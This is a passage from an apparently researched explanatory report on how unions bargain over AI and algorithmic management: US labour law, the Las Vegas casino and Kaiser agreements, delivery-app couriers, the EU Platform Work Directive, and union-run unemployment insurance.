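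That answer is reasonable if studios want AI mainly to save on pay, but less convincing if AI also saves them the expense of sets, travel and months of filming. Suppose a scene costs $20,000 in actors' pay and $200,000 in other expenses. If AI halved the other expenses, the studio would gain by using it even if it had to pay the actors twice.

The critics also overlook some rules outside the AI clauses. Since 2023 the writers' contract has set a minimum number of writers for many series. The studios tried to relax this requirement in 2026, but the guild kept it and extended another rule to more streaming and pay-television series. That rule requires studios to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, who runs the series. Like the East Coast dockers' rule of one operator per crane, these requirements prevent a studio from cutting those jobs merely because software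 makes writers faster, but they protect writers only on series that studios decide to make.

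## Casino and hospital contracts, and American law on replacing workers

Hollywood's unions negotiated over AI before the studios had much use for it. Other American unions may first hear of a new tool halfway through a contract that does not mention it. Federal labour law then determines whether the employer must negotiate before replacing anyone, which depends largely on why the employer wants the tool. Casino workers in Las Vegas dealt with this uncertainty by negotiating a contract that requires employers to bargain over AI. Unions at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health-care provider, instead got seats on a committee that discusses AI with managers.

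### Which decisions an employer must bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act requires private employers to bargain in good faith with a union over pay, hours and other conditions of employment. This duty also applies to changes an employer wants to make during a contract. Employers must bargain over the effects of almost any decision that eliminates jobs, so a union can ask for severance pay or transfers. But once the employer has decided on layoffs, the union has little leverage. Unions would much rather bargain over the decision itself, and two Supreme Court cases determine when they can.

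In *Fibreboard* (1964), a paper manufacturer got rid of its unionised maintenance workers and paid a contractor to do the same work. The Court held that the company should have bargained with the union first. The company's basic operation had not changed. It only wanted to pay less for maintenance, and a union can offer savings of its own.

In *First National Maintenance* (1981), a company that cleaned nursing homes stopped serving one of them in a dispute over its fee and dismissed its workers there. This time the Court held that the employer could decide alone to close part of its business, but had to bargain over the effects on its staff. The union had no influence over the fee. Three years later the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the act, ruled that employers must bargain over decisions based on labour costs, but not over those that change the nature or direction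 of the business.

Replacing workers with AI could fall on either side of this line. Suppose an insurer has 40 clerks who process claims forms, and it buys software to process the same forms for less. This closely resembles *Fibreboard*, with software in place of the contractor. If the insurer closes that service and launches an instant one that no clerk could provide, it can cite *First National Maintenance*. Many employers will want both to save money and to give customers a faster service. The Board required bargaining in two early cases about automated printing, but it decided them before *First National Maintenance* in 1981. It does not appear to have ruled yet on layoffs caused by AI.

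Employers can also argue that adopting AI is a decision about the direction of the business because they need it to survive. But almost any saving on labour helps a company survive, so accepting this argument would leave little of *Fibreboard*. It would be more practical to presume a duty to bargain whenever a tool leads directly to layoffs, unless the employer shows that labour costs played no part. The burden of proof would fall on the employer because it knows its own motives, which the union can usually only guess at.

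A union that wins this argument gains time, information and a chance to propose alternatives, but it gets no veto, because the employer can usually go ahead if talks deadlock. Many contracts also contain "management-rights" clauses that let employers make certain changes without bargaining, and the Board has repeatedly changed its standard for how specific such a clause must be.

The law is clearer on monitoring. The Board ruled in 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden surveillance cameras, according to *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. A union may therefore have a stronger legal claim to negotiate over software that monitors its members than over software that replaces them.

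### Automating during a strike

Under American law, an employer can't permanently replace workers who strike to protest against its breach of labour law, but it can permanently replace those who strike over pay or conditions. The Supreme Court allowed this in *Mackay Radio* (1938), reasoning that an employer must be able to keep its business going.

Neither rule directly settles whether an employer can permanently automate strikers' jobs. In *Fleetwood Trailer* (1967), the Court said that an employer who refuses to take strikers back needs "legitimate and substantial business justifications", and mentioned in passing that an employer might have eliminated a job to improve efficiency. Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the blog OnLabor, argues that automation begun during a strike looks like retaliation, so the law should presume it unlawful unless the employer proves otherwise, for instance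 by showing that the technology improved during the strike. Under this proposal, an employer who claimed that the strike had made people more expensive than machines would have to explain which costs had risen and why automation now made sense.

Employers might find this fairly easy. A company that tries software for six weeks because its staff are on strike may discover that it works well, and could then give an honest business reason for keeping it. Permanent automation is worse for strikers than permanent human replacements. Strikers replaced by other people have a right to return when jobs open up, which can happen when a replacement resigns, but automated jobs don't open up that way.

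Gantt's proposal also does not restrict temporary automation. An employer could use AI to keep operating during a strike and then take everybody back without breaking any rule, and the strike would cost it much less. In the bargaining model, that weakens the union even if its members get their jobs back.

Vogt and Subasinghe, lawyers at two international labour organisations, report that *Guardian* journalists on strike in late 2024 noticed "weird" headlines on the newspaper's site and realised that managers were generating them with AI. Weeks earlier, the head of the AI company Perplexity had offered the *New York Times* help during a strike by its technology staff. He later said he meant technical support, not replacements for journalists or engineers, but technical support was the strikers' job.

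Vogt and Subasinghe argue that international labour standards should treat such uses of AI like hiring replacement workers. A committee of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, has long held that employers may replace strikers only in essential services where the law forbids strikes, or in an acute national crisis. The committee has not yet considered AI. Vogt and Subasinghe say the standard is meant to stop employers from operating as before during a strike, so it should not matter who or what does the work. They add that permanently automating jobs in response to a strike amounts to dismissing people for striking, which ILO standards already condemn.

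This reading of the standard's purpose is persuasive, but it would be hard to apply to companies that already used AI. A newspaper that wrote half its headlines with AI before a strike, and still does, has not replaced any strikers. A rule could forbid employers to increase their use of AI during a strike, but an employer expecting a strike could increase it beforehand. The argument would also change little in the United States, which already allows the human replacements that the ILO committee condemns. If American courts treated AI exactly like a replacement worker, they would probably permit it in a strike over pay.

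### The casino workers' contract

The Culinary Union bargains for some 60,000 people who work in hospitality in Las Vegas and Reno. It first won rules on technology in 2018, in five-year contracts. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Pandemic accelerates adoption of self-service tech in resorts* reports that the contracts required notice, negotiations, free training and payments to people laid off because of new technology. In 2023, the union narrowly avoided a strike and extended these rules in contracts covering 40,000 workers. Its chief negotiator, Ted Pappageorge, told the Associated Press that technology was one of the last issues to be resolved (*As robot baristas and AI chefs debut at Vegas tech show*, Los Angeles Times, 2024).

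Under the 2023 contracts, employers must give six months' notice before introducing AI, robots or other new technology, and must bargain in good faith over any decision to use AI. The duty to bargain avoids having to prove motive under *Fibreboard*. Employers must also offer affected workers training. A worker whose job disappears because of technology can try to move to another department or take $2,000 for each year of service, with extended health and pension benefits. The Nevada Independent noted that nobody had released the official wording when the two sides reached their deal, so most public descriptions come from the union.

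The union also tried to cover tools that become more capable after they arrive. In the Culinary Union's *As VP meets with Las Vegas hospitality workers*, Pappageorge explains that the protections would apply even if AI eliminated jobs only some time after a casino introduced it. An employer could still blame a layoff on poor business, and the union would then have to show that technology was the cause.

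A worker with twelve years' service would get $24,000. Whether that would deter an employer depends partly on what the worker costs. The union estimated that average hourly pay would rise from about $26, including benefits, to $35 by the end of the contracts (Fortune, 2024). At $35 an hour, a full-time worker costs $72,800 a year, so the severance equals about four months' pay.

If a machine lasts five years, the severance adds $4,800 a year to its cost, or 7% of what the worker would have cost. The severance would therefore stop only projects that save very little. With the 30% saving that Acemoglu and Restrepo assumed in their study of automation, the employer would recover the $24,000 in about 13 months. The employer would owe much less to newer workers, since someone with two years' service gets only $4,000. It would owe nothing if it waited for people to leave and did not fill their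 jobs. The extended benefits add to the cost, but probably not enough to change the conclusion for most machines.

The money is more useful as compensation. If a worker's next job pays $10 an hour less, $24,000 covers the difference for about 14 months. That would help a barista get through retraining, but it wouldn't make up for lower pay over the rest of a career.

Pappageorge says the union has invoked the technology clauses "multiple times every month" since 2023, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Las Vegas hospitality braces for AI, but automation leads the way*. This suggests that employers are introducing relevant technology and that the union is watching them, but it doesn't show how many jobs the clauses have saved. Some jobs may also have survived because customers would notice if they were automated. Bill Werner, who teaches hospitality at the University of Nevada, Las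 Vegas, thinks the jobs most at risk are those with little customer contact, such as cooking and housekeeping, because guests won't notice the change.

Non-union competition also threatens the union less than it threatens most unions. Fortune (2025) reports that the Venetian, which had resisted the union for 25 years, and the new Fontainebleau have both signed contracts. The Venetian's workers got terms similar to those at the other big casinos, so the main competitors on the Strip face similar limits, as the Hollywood studios do. Hotels in New York bargain as an industry. Their old agreement let employers introduce technology without the union's consent, but the Hotel and Gaming Trades Council's *Enhanced job security* says that since July 2026 employers have had to give 120 days' notice and bargain first.

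### Who reviews an AI tool at Kaiser

Kaiser runs hospitals and clinics for 12.9 million members and has worked in partnership with many of its unions since 1997. It made its agreement on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 Kaiser nurses, technicians and other staff. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how 17 union and 17 management representatives drafted the agreement in more than 150 hours of meetings between May and August 2025. The researchers observed the meetings and some private union discussions, but no private management discussions. Kochan had earlier advised both sides on how to involve workers in AI, so the researchers have some stake in the agreement's success.

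The text, Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025), sets out roughly the following process for a new tool:

1. If the tool affects two or more of Kaiser's regions, management shares its plans with a national task force of five union and five management members. The task force can also agree to look at other large projects.
2. The task force discusses the tool and can bring in outside experts.
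3. It can recommend changes to the tool's development, introduction or training. Managers do not have to follow its recommendations or wait for them.
4. Local unions keep any rights they already have to notice and to bargaining over the tool's effects.
5. If the tool monitors productivity or performance, Kaiser must inform the local union. Any dispute goes through the local contract.

Workers can also start the process themselves. Kaiser has more than 3,500 "unit-based teams", in which staff and managers from the same department meet to improve how they work. Under the agreement, these teams get training in suggesting uses for AI, and Kaiser will improve a database so that other regions can see the teams' ideas.

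The agreement is vague about what information the task force receives and when. During the talks, union representatives repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools Kaiser already used. Managers replied that this might not be possible because different parts of the organisation buy their own technology. By contrast, a contract at Heartland, an American college, lets a joint committee demand vendor contracts, data collection rules and information about the likely effects on teachers' jobs, according to the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026).

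The longest argument was over when workers should become involved. The unions wanted a role from "inception", when managers first decide what problem they want a tool to solve. Some managers thought workers could realistically join only when Kaiser began planning how to introduce a tool it had already chosen. One warned that promising involvement from inception would lead to many grievances, because ideas and pilots start in so many places. The final text gives workers input into the life of a technology, "which may include" identifying problems and designing solutions. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* therefore overstates the agreement by saying that workers will have input at every stage.

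The two sides also argued over whether staff could override an AI system's advice. Managers said licensed professionals already had the legal authority to do so. Union members asked about workers without licences, whose experience might also lead them to disagree with the software. The agreement says AI should complement professional judgement, with "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but it does not say who decides what is appropriate.

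So the agreement does not let workers stop the employer from using a tool. Kochan and colleagues conclude that its statement of shared values sets no clear, enforceable limits. UNAC/UHCP, one of the unions, tells members in *Contracts & Bargaining* that the language ensures AI "does not come at the expense of" skilled professionals, but the text does not guarantee this.

Kaiser's workers do have strong protection against layoffs, but it comes from an older agreement. Kaiser promised them job and income security during restructuring and technological change in the early years of the partnership, and that promise remains in force. It helped when Kaiser introduced electronic medical records. *Kaiser Permanente workers rally for AI job protections*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports Kaiser's position that "AI automates tasks, not jobs." The promise makes that position more credible than it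 would be at a company that could dismiss people freely. It may also explain why the unions accepted a committee without a veto, since a nurse whose job is safe can suggest a use for AI without worrying that she will lose her job to it.

Pay was much more contentious. OPB's *Northwest Kaiser staff reach tentative deal after months of negotiations* (2026) reports that about 45,000 workers struck Kaiser for five days in October 2025, and one union struck for four weeks early in 2026. Kaiser stopped negotiating nationally in February, and in March the unions settled for the 21.5% wage increase it had first offered in October. Both sides still attached the AI agreement to the local contracts. Kaiser Permanente's *Alliance unions ratify new contracts* (2026) announced the approval of 52 of these contracts in April.

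Kochan and colleagues believe that traditional bargaining, in which each side defends fixed demands, could not have produced the AI agreement, but that is hard to know from one case. Hollywood's unions won more enforceable rules through traditional bargaining and long strikes, although those rules give workers fewer chances to suggest uses for AI. The researchers also acknowledge that few of the managers at the Kaiser talks had authority over technology purchases. The task force was due to start within 120 days of ratification, by about mid-August 2026. The researchers published their report in July, so it shows what the two sides agreed but not whether managers listen.

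### What different clauses prevent

One can compare these protections by what each would cost an employer that wanted to cut jobs. A hypothetical hotel has 50 desk clerks, each costing $72,800 a year. Eight leave voluntarily every year. New check-in software would let the hotel manage with 30 clerks, saving nearly $1.5 million a year before the cost of the software.

| Clause | Cost to the hotel of cutting 20 jobs | What the hotel can still do |
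|---|---|---|
| Six months' notice | About $650,000 in extra wages, or nothing if it plans ahead | Dismiss clerks when the notice ends |
| Severance of $2,000 per year of service | $480,000 if the clerks average 12 years | Dismiss clerks at once |
| No layoffs because of AI | About $1.8 million in extra wages | Leave vacancies unfilled |
| Human review of discipline | No direct cost | Cut jobs |
| Joint committee | Time spent in meetings | Ignore the committee's advice |

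Notice costs more than severance in this example, but only if the hotel could otherwise have used the software immediately. If delivery and testing take six months anyway, the hotel can give notice on the day it orders the software and lose nothing. Notice is more useful if the employer must bargain during the notice period, because the union can ask for something in return for cooperating.

A no-layoff promise is the strongest deterrent in the table. The hotel would need two and a half years to get from 50 clerks to 30 by leaving vacancies unfilled, and would pay surplus staff in the meantime. It could reduce that cost by giving them other useful work. All 20 jobs would still disappear eventually, and the loss would fall on people the hotel would otherwise have hired. The protection also depends on how the promise is worded. AFT reports that Eastern Illinois University promised in 2026 not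 to lay off union-represented staff "as a direct result" of generative AI. If the university introduced AI and cut jobs a year later because of a budget shortfall, it and the union could easily disagree about whether the promise applied.

Human review can protect workers from unfair dismissal. In 2023, the delivery company UPS agreed with the Teamsters union not to discipline drivers solely on the basis of tracking data, except for dishonesty. Managers must confirm the problem by direct observation or other evidence. This could save a driver from unfair dismissal but would not stop UPS from needing fewer drivers. The Center for American Progress points to another clause in the same contract, which says that if technology creates new work that replaces or changes union members' work, members must get the new work. The union would continue to represent workers at the company, though there may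 be fewer jobs.

A rule about who does the work can also protect some jobs directly. At the City University of New York, the teacher of every course must hold an instructional staff position. Like the docks' rule on crane operators, this rule stops the employer from leaving the work entirely to a machine, but it doesn't limit how many students a course can have.

Unions therefore usually need several clauses. The Canadian Union of Public Employees tells its branches that no single "AI clause" can protect workers and that they should review the whole contract. It is unclear how many unions have done so. DAIR's *Contract Language* describes a University of California, Berkeley inventory of technology provisions from more than 175 of over 500 contracts. That is roughly a third, but the provisions cover all kinds of workplace technology, and the contracts may not be typical.

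### When employers refuse

Some employers won't agree to any contract language on AI. In Ontario, a union sought a clause requiring hospitals to notify it whenever they expected to use AI. Hospital workers there may not strike, so an arbitration board sets the new contract's terms when negotiations fail. In August 2026 the board rejected the clause in a case covering 14,000 employees at 57 hospitals, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board reasoned that the contract's existing article on technological change was broad enough to include AI.

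The ruling was not a complete defeat for the union, which can quote the board's reasoning if a hospital later claims that an AI system falls outside the old article. But the union lost the chance to be told about every planned use of AI, including uses too minor to count as a technological change. The contract expires in March 2027, so the union can try again soon.

Unions in British Columbia say employers have refused even to discuss AI. Crystal Braunwarth of the BC Federation of Labour told Phan Nay (2026), in *Should Workers Get to Bargain on AI?*, that employers in several industries had made the same argument in bargaining, that nobody knows what AI is yet and it is changing too fast. At the British Columbia Institute of Technology, the faculty and staff association asked for a joint committee, disclosure of AI surveillance, and human review of hiring and disciplinary decisions. Chris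 Hudson, a vice-president of the institute, said the pace of change made it impractical to agree on wording. The institute already had an AI council made up of its own managers. The teachers' union says its employer would not discuss even a committee.

Rapid change is a good reason to avoid naming particular products in a contract, but it doesn't justify refusing notice or human review. An employer can promise to tell workers about a new tool without knowing what the tool will be. Film crews in the same province already have a contract that requires consultation before an employer deploys an AI tool, and protects workers from liability if a tool they were told to use infringes copyright. The contract borrows language from agreements that other film unions reached in 2023, and Braunwarth, who also represents the crews, says it "holds up" but needs updating.

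The institute's union dropped its AI proposals because they were not a top priority and it did not want to delay a settlement. The union's priorities probably explain the outcome better than the speed of the technology does. Management had little reason to concede on an issue that its staff were not prepared to strike over.

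## Delivery apps and management by algorithm

Unlike hospital and college staff, a courier who delivers meals for an app may have no manager, no workplace and, on paper, no employer. The argument that online markets can replace unions relies heavily on such workers. Yet the app's software makes many decisions that a manager would otherwise make, and unions have always negotiated over those. This counters the stronger claim, made by some people, that digital work leaves nothing to bargain over because each job is a separate deal with an independent contractor at a price set by software.

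### How an app manages its workers

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. On a typical delivery app it works roughly like this:

1. The courier logs in, and the app tracks her location through her phone.
2. When a customer orders, the software picks a courier and offers her the job at a price it has calculated.
3. She has a short time to accept or decline, and on some apps declining too often hurts her rating or her access to work.
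4. The app records how long she took, and the customer may rate her.
5. If her ratings fall too low or the system suspects fraud, the app can suspend her account, which companies call deactivation.

The freedom to turn down work can therefore be worth less than it seems. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), who work for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that drivers told the group they had accepted unsafe rides to protect their ratings. In the group's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. So roughly one in seven of the workers surveyed had lost access to their income over something they had not done. These are workers' own accounts, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.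 But regulators have found similar problems. In August 2026 the Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

Pay is harder to check than a suspension. Suppose an app pays €3 per delivery plus 50 cents a kilometre, then switches to €2.70 plus 60 cents without telling anyone. A three-kilometre trip still pays €4.50, but pay for a one-kilometre trip falls from €3.50 to €3.30, and pay for a five-kilometre trip rises from €5.50 to €5.70. A courier who makes 100 one-kilometre trips a week loses €20, but she can't tell whether the app changed the formula for everyone or is offering her less because of her rating. If she asks a colleague who makes long trips, he will say his pay has gone up.

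Fifty couriers who pooled their records could work out the formula. Academic researchers and worker advocacy groups have built tools for this purpose, including FairFare and the Shipt Calculator. *Organizing in the Digital Age* (Reiber, Chator and colleagues, 2026) describes these tools as ways to audit the algorithms behind gig work. But a courier who knows the formula still can't change it. If she objects, she can stop working for the app, but losing one courier will hardly affect it.

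Delivery workers have plenty to bargain over, including the pay formula, the weight of customer ratings and the grounds for suspension. Their low pay also shows a clear need for bargaining. A survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux found that they earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, about a third of the French minimum wage.

### Why couriers find it hard to organise

Most delivery apps have treated their couriers as self-employed, and in many countries only employees have a legal right to bargain collectively. The National Labor Relations Act, for example, does not cover independent contractors.

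Competition law is another risk, because a regulator can treat self-employed couriers who agree on a minimum fee like companies that fix prices. The European Commission reduced this risk in 2022 by saying it would not apply EU competition law to collective agreements on the working conditions of people who work alone through labour platforms, but it did not require the platforms to negotiate.

In 2020 Denmark's competition authority objected to the minimum fee that the cleaning platform Hilfr had set for its self-employed cleaners. Under a 2024 agreement with the union 3F, all Hilfr's cleaners are employees, so they can bargain over pay without breaking competition law. According to *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025), from Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working life, the agreement makes Hilfr fully responsible for its algorithms' decisions and requires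 it to explain them. Cleaners can contest those decisions through the Danish system for labour disputes.

Couriers are also scattered and often don't stay long. If 10% of an app's couriers leave each month, only about 28% of those working in January will still be there a year later. A union that signed up 400 of them in January would have about 113 left and would need to recruit nearly 300 more to get back to 400.

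Strikes are difficult too, because if many couriers log off, the app can raise the fee it pays per delivery to attract others. Someone who normally makes 20 deliveries a day at €4 could earn €120 instead of €80 by working through the strike at €6. The software thus keeps revenue coming in during a strike, as machines did in the earlier bargaining model, but it does so by finding other people to do the work.

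An app that counts every absence as unreliability will also penalise strikers afterwards, even if nobody intended it to. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system was unlawful because it reduced workers' access to shifts if they missed work, including when they were sick or on strike.

Unions have sometimes reached agreements despite these obstacles. In 2019 the British union GMB reached one with the parcel company Hermes, many of whose couriers were self-employed. Brunnerová, Ceccon and colleagues report in *Collective Bargaining Practices on AI and Algorithmic Management in European Services Sectors* that Hermes had to change its automated payment system so that couriers received at least the minimum wage and got their bonuses without having to claim them. The couriers also gained a way to challenge decisions made by technology.

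### Spain's Riders Law

In September 2020, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that a courier for the delivery app Glovo was an employee. The government, the two largest union federations and two employers' associations then negotiated a new law, and reached agreement in March 2021. *Ley 12/2021, de 28 de septiembre* (2021), published in the official gazette (BOE), has two main provisions.

Delivery workers are presumed to be employees if a company organises and controls their work through an algorithm on a digital platform. The presumption does not cover drivers who carry passengers or cleaners.

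The other requires companies in every industry to tell their works councils about the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind any algorithm or AI system that affects decisions on working conditions or on getting and keeping a job. A supermarket's works council, for example, could ask whether the scheduling software gives fewer hours to people who have been ill.

Couriers can use the second right only if they have the first, because self-employed people can't elect a works council. Just Eat, which employed its riders, signed a collective agreement with both union federations in December 2021. Glovo kept using self-employed riders and didn't announce that it would employ them until December 2024. Spanish authorities are seeking about €450 million from Glovo in unpaid contributions and fines.

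The law does not let a works council block an algorithm or demand changes to it. It also leaves trade secrets protected, so a company might admit that ratings affect shifts but refuse to show the code. A union can still use that admission in bargaining, because it would know what to ask for.

### What the EU directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers all kinds of work through platforms and goes into much more detail. Platforms must tell workers' representatives:

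- which systems they use, or are about to introduce, to monitor workers or make decisions about them
- what data these systems collect, including customers' ratings
- the main factors behind automated decisions and how much each one counts
- the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment

Platforms must give representatives this information before they start using a system, before they make any change that affects working conditions, and whenever representatives ask for it. In the pay example above, representatives would learn about the new formula before couriers lost any money. Platforms must also consult representatives about such changes but don't need their consent.

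Understanding the information may require an expert, and few unions can afford one, Euronews (2025) reported. The directive partly solves this problem by requiring platforms with more than 250 workers in a country to pay the reasonable costs of an expert chosen by the workers' representatives.

Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide someone to discuss it with. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply.

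How much human review helps will depend on how much time reviewers get. A reviewer who has to confirm 300 suspensions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, and will probably approve nearly all of them. The directive requires platforms to have enough trained staff to oversee their systems, but sets no minimum number. Those staff must have the authority to overrule the systems, and are protected from dismissal for doing so. Platforms must also evaluate their automated decisions with workers' representatives at least every two years, and the representatives can raise the problem of too little review time then.

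Several rules protect organising directly. Platforms may not process workers' private conversations, including those with their representatives, or use personal data to infer who belongs to a union or predict who will take collective action. They must also give workers a private way to contact one another.

These limits on the use of data, and the right to a human decision, cover self-employed workers as well as employees. The rights of representatives are less certain for the self-employed, because national law may not recognise anyone as representing them. Employment status therefore still matters. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly classify one in five of their workers as self-employed.

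### The December 2026 deadline

A directive tells EU countries what their laws must achieve, and each country then has to pass its own. According to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), only four of the 27 countries met this directive's deadline of December 2, 2026: Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive. Spain missed the deadline, although it had regulated delivery work five years earlier.

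Some of the largest countries are well behind. Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that Germany and Denmark were among eight countries that had not published a draft law, and that France's labour minister had said the country would be late. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions fear some governments will use implementation to weaken existing protections.

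The delay matters because workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into law. A courier in Berlin whose app suspends her automatically must rely on older rules, such as those on data protection. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, but such cases take years. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers.

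### How many unions have negotiated over AI

Laws like these give unions information, which unions then have to use in negotiations. Eurofound reported in 2025 that 20% of service-sector unions had a collective agreement addressing AI and 42% were in discussions or negotiations about it.

These figures come from a study by Brunnerová and colleagues, written for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and UNI Europa, a European federation of service-sector unions. The researchers surveyed UNI Europa's member unions online between May and September 2023 and received 148 responses from 32 countries, but only 90 people answered these questions. The 42% is therefore about 38 people, and the 20% about 18. Another 69% said they had no such agreement, and 11% did not know.

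The 20% was probably too high for 2023, because unions already interested in AI had more reason to respond and the survey defined AI broadly enough to include ordinary software for monitoring staff remotely. The 42% includes talks that fell short of collective bargaining. When the researchers read 31 agreements that mentioned AI or algorithmic management, they found mostly general references to technology, although some Italian, German, Norwegian and Spanish agreements contained detailed rules.

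Many unions wanted to negotiate over what couriers lack. About 68% of respondents were not bargaining over a right to challenge automated decisions but wanted to, and 60% said the same about access to an outside data expert.

Agreements have become more common since then. WageIndicator's *Shaping the Future of Work* (2026), an interview with two of the project's organisers, reports that a second round of research in 2025 found many new clauses on AI, especially in Spain and Italy. The new Italian agreements often set rules for particular tools, such as chatbots in call centres. In 2023, only 110 of Spain's 1,773 collective agreements (6%) regulated the introduction of new technology of any kind.

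There are many more known cases of unions signing clauses about algorithms than of unions getting an algorithm changed. The change to Hermes's payment system is one of the few clear examples of the latter. Oliver Philipp of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung told WageIndicator that even the best agreement is worthless if managers ignore it, and that works councils need help checking whether managers comply.

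### How employers use technology against organising

Employers can use similar technology to stop workers from forming a union at all. In *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing*, Reiber, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied three American union campaigns, at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They looked for uses of technology that recurred in all three, drawing on 142 documents that included news reports, organisers' accounts, legal filings and reports of leaked Amazon papers.

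The study found the four tactics named in its title. "Surveillance" means monitoring workers for signs of organising, "spacing" means keeping them apart, "screaming" means flooding them with anti-union messages, and "scabbing" means using technology to get strikers' work done. Surveillance was the most common, accounting for 33 of the 95 instances counted.

During a 2024 strike by graduate workers at Boston University, a dean suggested that teaching staff might use generative AI to give students feedback. The university said it did not believe AI could replace its teaching assistants.

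The study shows that employers can use these tactics, but not how often they do. The researchers chose campaigns in which technology was known to have played a role, and did not seek the employers' accounts. They disclose that one of the researchers had taken part in the Boston campaign. They also left out platform workers, because American law gives most of them no route to a recognised union. Couriers may be more exposed to surveillance and spacing, since the app already tracks their location and they have no shared workplace.

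The EU's ban on using data to predict union activity would prohibit some of this surveillance, but it applies only to labour platforms, so it would not cover a warehouse or café. In its December 2025 resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general.

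### Organising by group chat

Workers also use technology to organise. Starbucks baristas in Buffalo, New York, voted 19 to 8 for a union in December 2021, and workers at hundreds of other cafés then petitioned for one. Each café has at most a few dozen staff, so the workers did much of their planning online, and one Boston organiser said there was "no organizing without WhatsApp".

The quotation comes from the other 2026 study, *Organizing in the Digital Age*. Reiber and colleagues interviewed 17 American workers who had used text-based tools such as Discord, WhatsApp or Slack to organise, in industries including technology, higher education and legal services. The researchers concluded that these tools had been essential to recent union successes but also created problems with security, information overload and trust.

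These problems get worse as a group grows. If 200 couriers each post five messages a day, everyone has 1,000 to read, and a vote on strike dates can get lost among complaints about a restaurant. A larger group is also more likely to include somebody who passes messages to the company. If organisers admit only people they know, the group is safer but can't reach most of the workforce.

Seventeen interviews can reveal such problems but not how common they are. People who have spent months in a union chat are also likely to think it worthwhile, and the study could not compare their campaigns with similar ones that had no chat. Results were less encouraging in 2008, when the British public-service union UNISON set up websites as "virtual branches". These did little to increase participation, and some local branches dropped out because of the cost. The researchers blame the union's leaders for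 imposing the project from above. That is plausible, but the baristas also had a grievance and a vote to win, and a website can't provide either.

Couriers keep in touch online instead of meeting in a canteen or at a factory gate, as workers used to. One message about a strike can reach 500 of them within seconds. Each courier then has to judge whether the others will stay logged off when the app raises the fee it pays them to €6.

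## Unions that serve people without jobs

Unlike a courier who logs off during a strike, a laid-off claims clerk has no work to withhold, and she will probably stop paying union dues as well. Even in Sweden, one of the most unionised countries in the world, only 29% of unemployed people belonged to a union in 2025, compared with 66% of employees, according to the Swedish National Mediation Office's *Collective agreement coverage and the labour market organisations 2025*. To keep unemployed members, a union has to offer something they need while out of work, such as an income or help finding a job. It also needs a threat other than a strike to win anything for them.

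### Unemployment insurance run by unions

Under the Ghent system, named after a Belgian city, unions help run unemployment insurance. Unlike the one-time severance payments in Las Vegas casino contracts, this insurance keeps paying workers while they look for jobs. In Denmark, Finland and Sweden, joining an unemployment fund is voluntary, and most funds have links to a union. Members pay a monthly fee, the state adds a subsidy, and the fund pays benefits based on past earnings. People who never joined a fund usually get much less. In Belgium's hybrid version, insurance is compulsory and funded by social security contributions and taxes, and unions pay out the benefits to their own members.

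Membership in an unemployment fund is worth more to people who expect to lose their jobs. If it would pay a member an extra 10,000 kronor a month during six months out of work, the total is 60,000 kronor. At a 2% yearly risk of a layoff, membership is then worth an average of 1,200 kronor a year, the same as a fee of 100 kronor a month. At a 10% risk, it is worth 6,000 kronor a year. Union density did rise when jobs disappeared in the early 1990s. Between 1990 and 1993, it rose by seven percentage points in Finland, where unemployment went from 3.1% to 16.5%, and by four points in Sweden, where unemployment went from 2.4% to 10.2%. Part of the rise may have occurred because temporary workers, who seldom join unions, tend to lose their jobs first, which leaves a higher share of union members among those still employed.

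These figures come from the Swedish sociologist Anders Kjellberg, who also points out in *Changes in union density in the Nordic countries* (2025) that people in all three Nordic countries can join a union's fund without joining the union. About a quarter of the members of Swedish union funds do so. When researchers asked Swedish union members in 2019 why they belonged, the top four reasons were, in order, help in a dispute with the employer, extra income insurance, access to the fund, and a better chance of keeping one's job during layoffs. The last three concern losing a job, but access to the fund rested partly on a misunderstanding, since it doesn't require union membership. The extra insurance does require membership. It tops up the ordinary benefit, which has a ceiling, so it does little for low-paid workers whose wages never reach the ceiling.

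Kjellberg (2026), in *Den svenska modellen 2026*, gives union density for these countries and for similar ones without the system.

| Country | Unions help run unemployment insurance | Density in 2000 | Latest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Yes | 81% | 69% (2025) |
| Denmark | Yes | 74% | 68% (2025) |
| Finland | Yes | 74% | 51% (2024) |
| Belgium | Yes | 57% | 48% (2023) |
| Norway | No | 51% | 51% (2024) |
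| Netherlands | No | 22% | 14% (2023) |
| Germany | No | 20% | 14% (2024) |
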